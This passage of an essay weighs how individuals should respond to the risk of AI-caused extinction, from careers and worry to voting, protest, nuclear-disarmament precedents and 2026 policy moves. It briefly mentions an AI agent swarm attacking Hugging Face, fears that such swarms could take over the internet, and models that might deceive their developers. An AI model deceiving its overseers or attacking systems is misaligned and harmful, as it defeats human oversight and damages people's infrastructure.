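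Much of the 20-year-old's reading could not have changed what she did, whichever expert was right. *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), by a leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, makes this complaint about people who work on the problem full time. It argues that most new forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive make no difference to anyone who already has a sound plan, and that people follow them partly because it feels like a game. The 20-year-old can likewise ask whether a piece of news would change her choice of career. If she would switch to electrical work at 42%, news that moves her estimate from 35% to 50% would make her switch, but news that moves it from 15% to 20% would not.

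Activity can also relieve worry. Strad, a new graduate in the technology industry, writes that working on articles about AI's future eases his anxiety and gives him some sense of control. This relief doesn't depend on the articles changing anything, and his feeling of control is not evidence that he has any. Therapy may help people in severe distress without requiring them to change their minds about the danger. *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* (Lindhe, Berg and colleagues, 2024) reports that this kind of treatment has shown promise for climate distress. Nobody has yet shown that it works for fear of AI.

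### How much to look

Even people who think doom is likely mostly agree with Barak's advice about everyday life. Mowshowitz's central claim in 2023 was that a normal life is worth living even if the chance of doom is very high. He advised worried readers to have children if they wanted them, and thought that living as if there were no tomorrow might be fun for a week or a month but would soon feel empty. He would not hide the danger from his own children, but he saw no purpose in telling a child that she might not get to grow up.

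*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) is a harder test, because its author, who posts as Ruby, puts humanity's chances at perhaps 3% or 5%. Ruby has an infant daughter and doubts that she will reach adolescence. Yet the guide recommends sleep, friends, hobbies and good meals, partly because people need these to work well and partly because any happiness they have now still counts even if the future never comes. The high estimate of risk does change the plan by giving more weight to the present, as it did in the retirement table.

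They disagree about how much attention to give the danger. Barak wants people to take precautions and then stop thinking about it. Mowshowitz observes that many people who believe in the danger keep that belief separate from the rest of their lives, and he considers this far from the worst response because it at least spares them despair and ruinous decisions. Ruby rejects this separation, advising readers in the guide "Don't look away" and asking whether a person who never thinks about doom is any better off than one who doesn't believe in it.

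She can be, if her belief has already changed what she does. Someone who has adjusted her savings, chosen a flexible career and given a little money to a campaign is acting on her estimate even in weeks when she never thinks about it. But Ruby is right that this can't last for ever. If she never looks, she won't notice new ways to help, or that the evidence on automation has passed the point at which she planned to change careers.

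In the guide, Ruby says that the right share of time to spend thinking about doom is neither 0% nor 100%, and that most people are much too close to 0%. Ruby expects to spend too much time on it and to suffer a bit as a result. Readers who can think of nothing else should, in Ruby's view, treat that as a mental health problem as well as a response to the facts. Ruby suggests a therapy in which people face the painful thoughts without performing their usual rituals to escape them. One commenter thought the guide was itself somewhat like a ritual, because Ruby kept explaining the same doom in slightly different ways.

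More practically, the content writer's readers advised her to set aside a fixed time for research and keep the rest of the day free. For most people even a daily session would be too much. The 20-year-old could look at the evidence on automation twice a year and lose very little by ignoring it in between.

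## The argument that the public needs to know

Barak advises ordinary people to take precautions and then stop thinking about the danger, and he asks governments to prepare for it. These recommendations conflict, because elected governments tend to prepare for what voters press them about. If everyone who fears AI adjusted their savings and then stopped thinking about it, legislators would not hear from them.

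### The case for telling people

The people who build AI would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so they have a reason to be careful, but they don't bear the whole risk. If an AI company with 8,000 employees made a product that killed all 8 billion people, its staff would be one in a million of the dead. Each employee faces the same chance of dying as a farmer in Peru but also gets a salary and shares in the company, so a gamble that is terrible for the farmer could still look attractive to her.

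One reply is that the farmer gains too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Benefits like these might well be worth some risk, but the head of an AI company has no special claim to decide for the farmer how much.

Competition makes it harder for AI developers to hold back, even when they want to. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to use those tools. If more than a thousand insiders need the government's help with this, the public has a reason to press the government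 too.

Whether government listens may depend on how highly voters rank the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues that get little public attention, and they expect the technology lobby to win by default if the public stays quiet. They also cite a count of nearly 300 American interest groups credited with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. The count shows that organised pressure can work, but not how often, because it leaves out the groups that failed.

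People also have to prepare before the harm occurs. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet, and a legislature that started drafting a law on the day of such an attack would be too late. But people can prepare too early. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned about as little from the models of the time as psychologists could learn about people from bacteria. The people who signed that year's open letter might answer that governments could still have used the time to prepare.

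### A say in the risk

Suppose a town of 50,000 people holds a referendum on whether a company may store explosive chemicals at the edge of town. One resident's vote will almost certainly not change the result, but she is still entitled to vote and to know what is in the tanks, because an explosion could destroy her house. The company could hardly justify keeping the contents secret because her vote wouldn't have mattered.

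This democratic argument holds even if public pressure achieves very little, and people who disagree about most of AI policy accept some version of it. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for a protest in October, calls for the people to determine AI's future instead of "big tech CEOs". The British group Pull The Plug does not want governments and technology companies to make the decisions alone, and has invited people to discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI. In such an assembly, a small group of ordinary people studies a question at length so that the rest of the public does not have to.

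Having a say has to mean that the decision is made fairly, not that each person can veto it. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them, and nobody could drive if each pedestrian had to consent. An American election is not obviously fair to the Peruvian farmer, who has no vote in it.

The public might also choose to continue AI development. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in Politico's September poll, 48% thought AI was good enough and wanted a pause in its development, while 31% wanted to carry on. If those figures had been reversed, the democratic argument would have favoured carrying on, so anyone who wants a pause regardless of public opinion needs a different argument.

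A right to be told also does not create a duty to listen. A resident who throws away the leaflet about the tanks has wronged nobody. The duty falls on whoever counts the votes, and on the company and the council, which must tell her about the tanks in words she can understand.

### One person's political act

Suppose a woman is considering a political act, such as voting for a candidate because of his policy on AI. The act has a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive, and the policy would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Her own chance of survival rises by:

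1/10,000,000 × 0.001 = 1/10,000,000,000

That is 1 in 10 billion. If one car trip in 3.5 million ends in a fatal accident, driving to the polling station and back would endanger her thousands of times more than her vote protected her. For humanity as a whole, the same act looks very different:

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000,000 = 0.8 lives saved in expectation

If ten million people act and that is enough to pass the policy, each person's chance of survival rises by 1 in 1,000, which saves an expected 8 million lives. Each participant gains ten million times as much from the group's effort as from her own. This is the collective action problem, and it explains why someone who cares only about herself will stay home and hope that others act.

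The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that one vote in the 2008 US presidential election had about a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive in a few closely fought states, but only 1 in 60 million on average. For a decisive vote to change AI policy, the winner would also have to pass a policy that the loser would not have passed. Nobody has a good estimate of the chance that a phone call or a signature would be decisive.

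The policy could also do harm, for example by driving AI research to a country that takes less care. If it has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected cut is only 0.02 points. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Expected lives saved by one act |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.8 |
| The chance of being decisive is 1 in 60 million | 0.13 |
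| There is a 40% chance that the policy raises the risk instead | 0.16 |
| The policy changes the risk by only 0.01 points | 0.08 |
| All three of these changes | 0.003 |

The last row still comes to one life saved for about every 375 people who act, which is worth an hour of anyone's time. But if the policy is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, the expected number of lives saved is zero, however many are at stake. If it is more likely to raise the risk, she should not act. So whether she has picked a good policy matters more than anything else in the table.

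She must also care at least a little about strangers. If she values a stranger's life at a thousandth of her own, the 0.8 lives become 0.0008, which is still 8 million times her personal benefit. And she must be willing to act on small chances. Someone who follows Buffon and ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 would reject the calculation, but would also have little reason to vote in any national election, except perhaps a sense of duty.

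### Nuclear protest

The example assumes that public pressure can change policy on a danger to all of humanity. People have tried this before, with nuclear weapons.

In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of the crew later died. Protest groups formed in several countries over the next few years. Families sent around 300,000 baby teeth to researchers in St. Louis, who measured the strontium-90 in them. Bomb tests produced this radioactive substance, and children were taking it in with their milk. In November 1961, 50,000 American women, by the organisers' count, went on strike for a day to demand an end to testing. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

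The historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, gives the movement much of the credit for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. He cites Norman Cousins, a founder of the American protest group SANE, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and then helped to campaign for the treaty when Kennedy feared that the Senate would reject it. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Another historian, Marc Trachtenberg, explains the treaty largely as part of a wider settlement between the superpowers, in which keeping nuclear weapons out of West German hands mattered a great deal. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both leaders ten months earlier.

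These accounts are partly compatible, since protest can build public support for a treaty that leaders want for other reasons. But the Cuban crisis shows why the effect of a protest is hard to measure, because people march when a danger seems great, and presidents are afraid of it then too.

The freeze movement of the 1980s is a less clear success. It grew from a proposal by Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, that both superpowers should stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York on June 12, 1982, and that autumn voters backed a freeze in nine of the ten states that voted on it. The House of Representatives passed a version in 1983. Ronald Reagan opposed it, won 49 states in the 1984 election, and never agreed to a freeze. Yet in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that got rid of a whole class of missiles.

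Scholars explain this in different ways. Wittner argues that the protests pushed Reagan into negotiations. Beth Fischer, a political scientist, finds that Reagan's policy had already changed by January 1984, before Gorbachev came to power, and attributes the change largely to his growing fear of an accidental war. Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for decades. Others credit Gorbachev, or NATO's decision to deploy new missiles in Europe despite enormous protests, which gave the Soviet Union something to bargain over.

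The freeze movement therefore achieved something, but it can't be credited with producing the 1987 treaty. The test ban is the better precedent, because the protesters asked for an end to testing and got most of what they asked for. Still, Trippenbach and colleagues overstate the influence of the 1950s and 1960s movement when they credit it with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of a proposal President Eisenhower made in 1953, before most of the protest groups existed.

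### What followed the September warnings

AI policy moved quickly after Coxon resigned, though not always because of him. On September 3, five days before his post, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development, according to SmarterArticles. They released the full text on September 23, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill to ban superintelligence on the day Coxon resigned. The uproar that followed the resignation therefore can't have prompted any of the three politicians to propose a ban.

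Amodei published an essay on September 12 proposing three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety work. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted three chief executives now calling for a global slowdown. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct.

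Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI's growing role in building new AI and the attack on Hugging Face. Public opinion wasn't one of them. The timing suggests the uproar may have hurried him, but his employees had been asking for much the same thing since July.

*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) calls the move a rare moment of agreement among the companies and warns that other forces are still pushing for acceleration. The most powerful of these was President Trump, who on September 14 called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he considered a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needed. To cast suspicion on the companies, he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. But if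 the rules really would ruin the companies, asking for them is better evidence of sincere fear than a warning that costs them nothing.

Few people protested. In February 2026, about 300 people had marched past AI companies' offices in London, then the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters on September 17, nine days after Coxon's post. The nationwide protest on October 20 included a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters (KQED, *'Freeze AI Now'*, 2026). International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026) reported more than 100 people outside Anthropic when its shares began trading in November. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported around 1,000 people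 at a rally by the campaign group PauseAI on November 21 and hundreds at a march through London on December 5. The biggest protests were growing, but the nuclear freeze movement's crowd in New York was about a thousand times larger than any of them.

Britain's government changed its position more than America's. On September 11 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they asked him to back Sobel's bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government rejected the bill. But by November 30, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham had promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, set up a Cabinet committee on it and called for four "guardrails".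 One is that developers should tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.

Burnham attributed his concern to recent conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and also mentioned an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that appeared to have used AI. He did not mention protesters or polls. British voters had rarely raised AI unprompted, so the government had acted on an issue that was a low priority for the public. In the United States, most adults saw at least a moderate risk to humanity from AI, but the Sanders-Casar bill had not become law by December.

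The autumn's events therefore only weakly support the argument from salience. Expert briefings did more in Britain than public concern appears to have done in America, where the president opposed regulation. It may be too soon to judge, since nine years passed between the fishing boat and the test ban treaty, but campaigners have less time than that if Amodei is right about how fast AI is advancing.

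### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Guardian in September that Terminator scenarios were a large distraction from real issues. The complaint is old. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on risk assessment, discusses a *Nature* editorial that called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive and asked people to talk about AI's actual risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords took a similar view but added that it could not rule out catastrophe.

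If they are right, warnings about extinction could leave the public less protected against the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this on 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. If reading about extinction distracted people, they should have given lower ratings to present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

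| Experiment | Question about present harms | Change after reading about extinction | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Second | How likely are they? (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second | How great would the impact be? (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | Can AI cause them? (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
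| Third | How likely are they? (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Third | How great would the impact be? (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and they adjusted the P values because, at the usual cut-off of 0.05, three or four hypotheses would look true by chance even if none were. Only one of the seven changes is a fall, and it just misses the cut-off. The only change that clearly passes is a rise in concern about present harms.

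Participants also rated present harms as more likely than extinction, regardless of what they had read. In a University of Zurich announcement, Gilardi concluded that the debate shouldn't be "either-or".

The experiments have limits. Participants came from an online panel balanced for ideology and gender, and they read five headlines once. The control group read nothing, so part of any change could come simply from reading about AI. The experiments could also have missed small shifts, even with samples of this size. More importantly, the Lords were worried about policymakers, but the experiments tested the public. People can easily care about two things at once, but parliaments have limited sitting days and newspapers have limited space on the front page.

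Events in the autumn suggest that the two concerns can reinforce each other. Burnham's announcement about losing control of AI came with a promise to toughen the cyber security rules for health, energy and water services. Irreplaceable listed a nurses' union, Public Citizen and Food & Water Watch as partners in its walkout, alongside the group Stop the AI Race. These are only a few favourable cases, and some officials have surely set aside work on biased software to work on superintelligence.

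*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that people in rich countries can focus on reducing future suffering and overlook suffering that already exists elsewhere, such as the effects of misinformation in Kenya. This is a disagreement about whose harms should come first. No experiment on Americans and Britons could settle it, and it would remain even if nobody were distracted.

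### Bad laws, false alarms and party politics

Frightened legislators can write bad laws, and Robbins argues that the British bill promoted by the campaign group ControlAI would be one. The bill would cover "precursor" technologies and any resource that someone might reasonably expect to "materially assist" the development of superintelligence. He argues that this could include the chips in a phone, the graphics card in a games console, or even a shipping container of rare books intended as training data. The maximum sentence would be life in prison. He adds that superintelligence doesn't exist, that nobody is developing it in Britain, and that the word has no workable definition.

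The bill's supporters have a good reply to the point about Britain. Stan reports that their letter asks Burnham to build "a coalition of the willing", so they see a national ban as a step towards a treaty that would bind the countries where companies are developing the technology. It also makes sense to ban something before it exists if it would be too dangerous once it did. The supporters are less convincing on the bill's drafting. Sobel wants "a clear framework where superintelligent AI cannot be created", but the wording Robbins quotes is not clear.

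Parliament could fix some of this by exempting consumer devices and setting a minimum amount of computing power. The missing definition is more serious, because a company can't obey a ban if nobody can say what would break it. A backbencher's bill seldom becomes law without the government's help, so its main use is to start a debate where such faults come out.

In an essay reposted in *How to Worry About AI* (Welborn, 2026), the conservative writer Oren Cass complains more broadly that the fight between catastrophism and complacency has left too little room for pragmatism on AI, as it once did on climate change. He doesn't think either risk is a hoax, and he accepts that his habit of rejecting predictions of cataclysm would serve him badly if a cataclysm were imminent. His complaint is a fair criticism of how people raise the alarm, but it isn't a reason to keep quiet, because legislators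 who first hear about a danger after a disaster will have even less time to draft laws carefully.

Repeated warnings may also reduce people's trust. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. Warnings about AI are especially prone to this problem. Even if Hubinger's 10% is exactly right, there is a 90% chance that the decade will end with everyone alive and many people concluding that he was wrong. Coxon took a bigger risk when he told the BBC that the worst case was two years away, or as little as six months in one scenario, because most listeners will remember the date and forget that it was a worst case.

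There is no sign yet that warnings about AI have lost their audience, since Coxon's drew far more attention than similar ones in 2024 and February 2026. But people who issue them could protect their credibility by predicting what they expect to see along the way. Amodei's fear about the internet is useful because people can check it. If no swarm is capable of such an attack by September 2027, everyone will be able to see that he was too pessimistic on that point.

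In the United States the issue has already become more partisan. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. His adviser David Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) notes that Trump compared the fear of AI to warnings about climate change. Polls also show a gap between the parties, and once voters treat a belief as a sign of party loyalty, better evidence may not change many minds.

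Campaigners can't entirely prevent the issue from becoming partisan, because a president can pick a fight with them. Keeping quiet would not help much either, since an issue that neither party cares about is no better off than one that a single party supports. But partisanship isn't inevitable. The British letter had Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party signatories. Which danger campaigners emphasize may also matter. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, warnings about AI and weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while people in both parties cared about children's safety.

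### What is worth knowing

A woman who knows only that AI might kill everyone can't tell which policies would reduce the danger. She may be alarmed enough to join a demonstration, but she won't know what to ask for, and the political example showed that her action is useless or harmful if she supports the wrong policy.

The campaigners against nuclear tests had more specific information. They knew that the tests released strontium-90, that it reached children through milk, and that the harm would largely stop if three governments stopped exploding bombs in the open air. The closest equivalent for AI might be Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators. A voter can understand it quickly because banks already have supervisors who work alongside their staff. She can ask a candidate whether he would require it of every leading AI company and later check whether he voted for it, whereas asking him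 to "do something about AI" wouldn't commit him to anything.

She would also have to know that although evaluators might discover that a model is deceiving its developers, they could not stop a rival in another country from building the same thing. An honest campaign would tell her this, even if it dampened some enthusiasm.

Not everyone needs to know this much. Trippenbach and colleagues sorted their survey respondents into 20 groups and identified five that were more willing to take civic action and either more worried about AI or more exposed to it at work. If a few million such people understood the main proposals and pressed for them, the rest of the public could pay much less attention, just as most passengers fly safely without following aviation safety.

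Trippenbach and colleagues propose reaching people through specific harms that are easy to imagine, and they have quite good evidence that people respond to these. Americans hardly ever searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when news spread of teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. They hope that concern about jobs and children will draw attention to AI in general and create demand for measures against the larger dangers.

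But people who worry about a specific harm may be satisfied once someone deals with that harm. Jain reports that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the widespread problems they fear. Neither policy would keep a superintelligence under control. Similarly, the test ban took most of the fallout out of children's milk, and many of the protesters stopped campaigning. Yet the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before, all underground.
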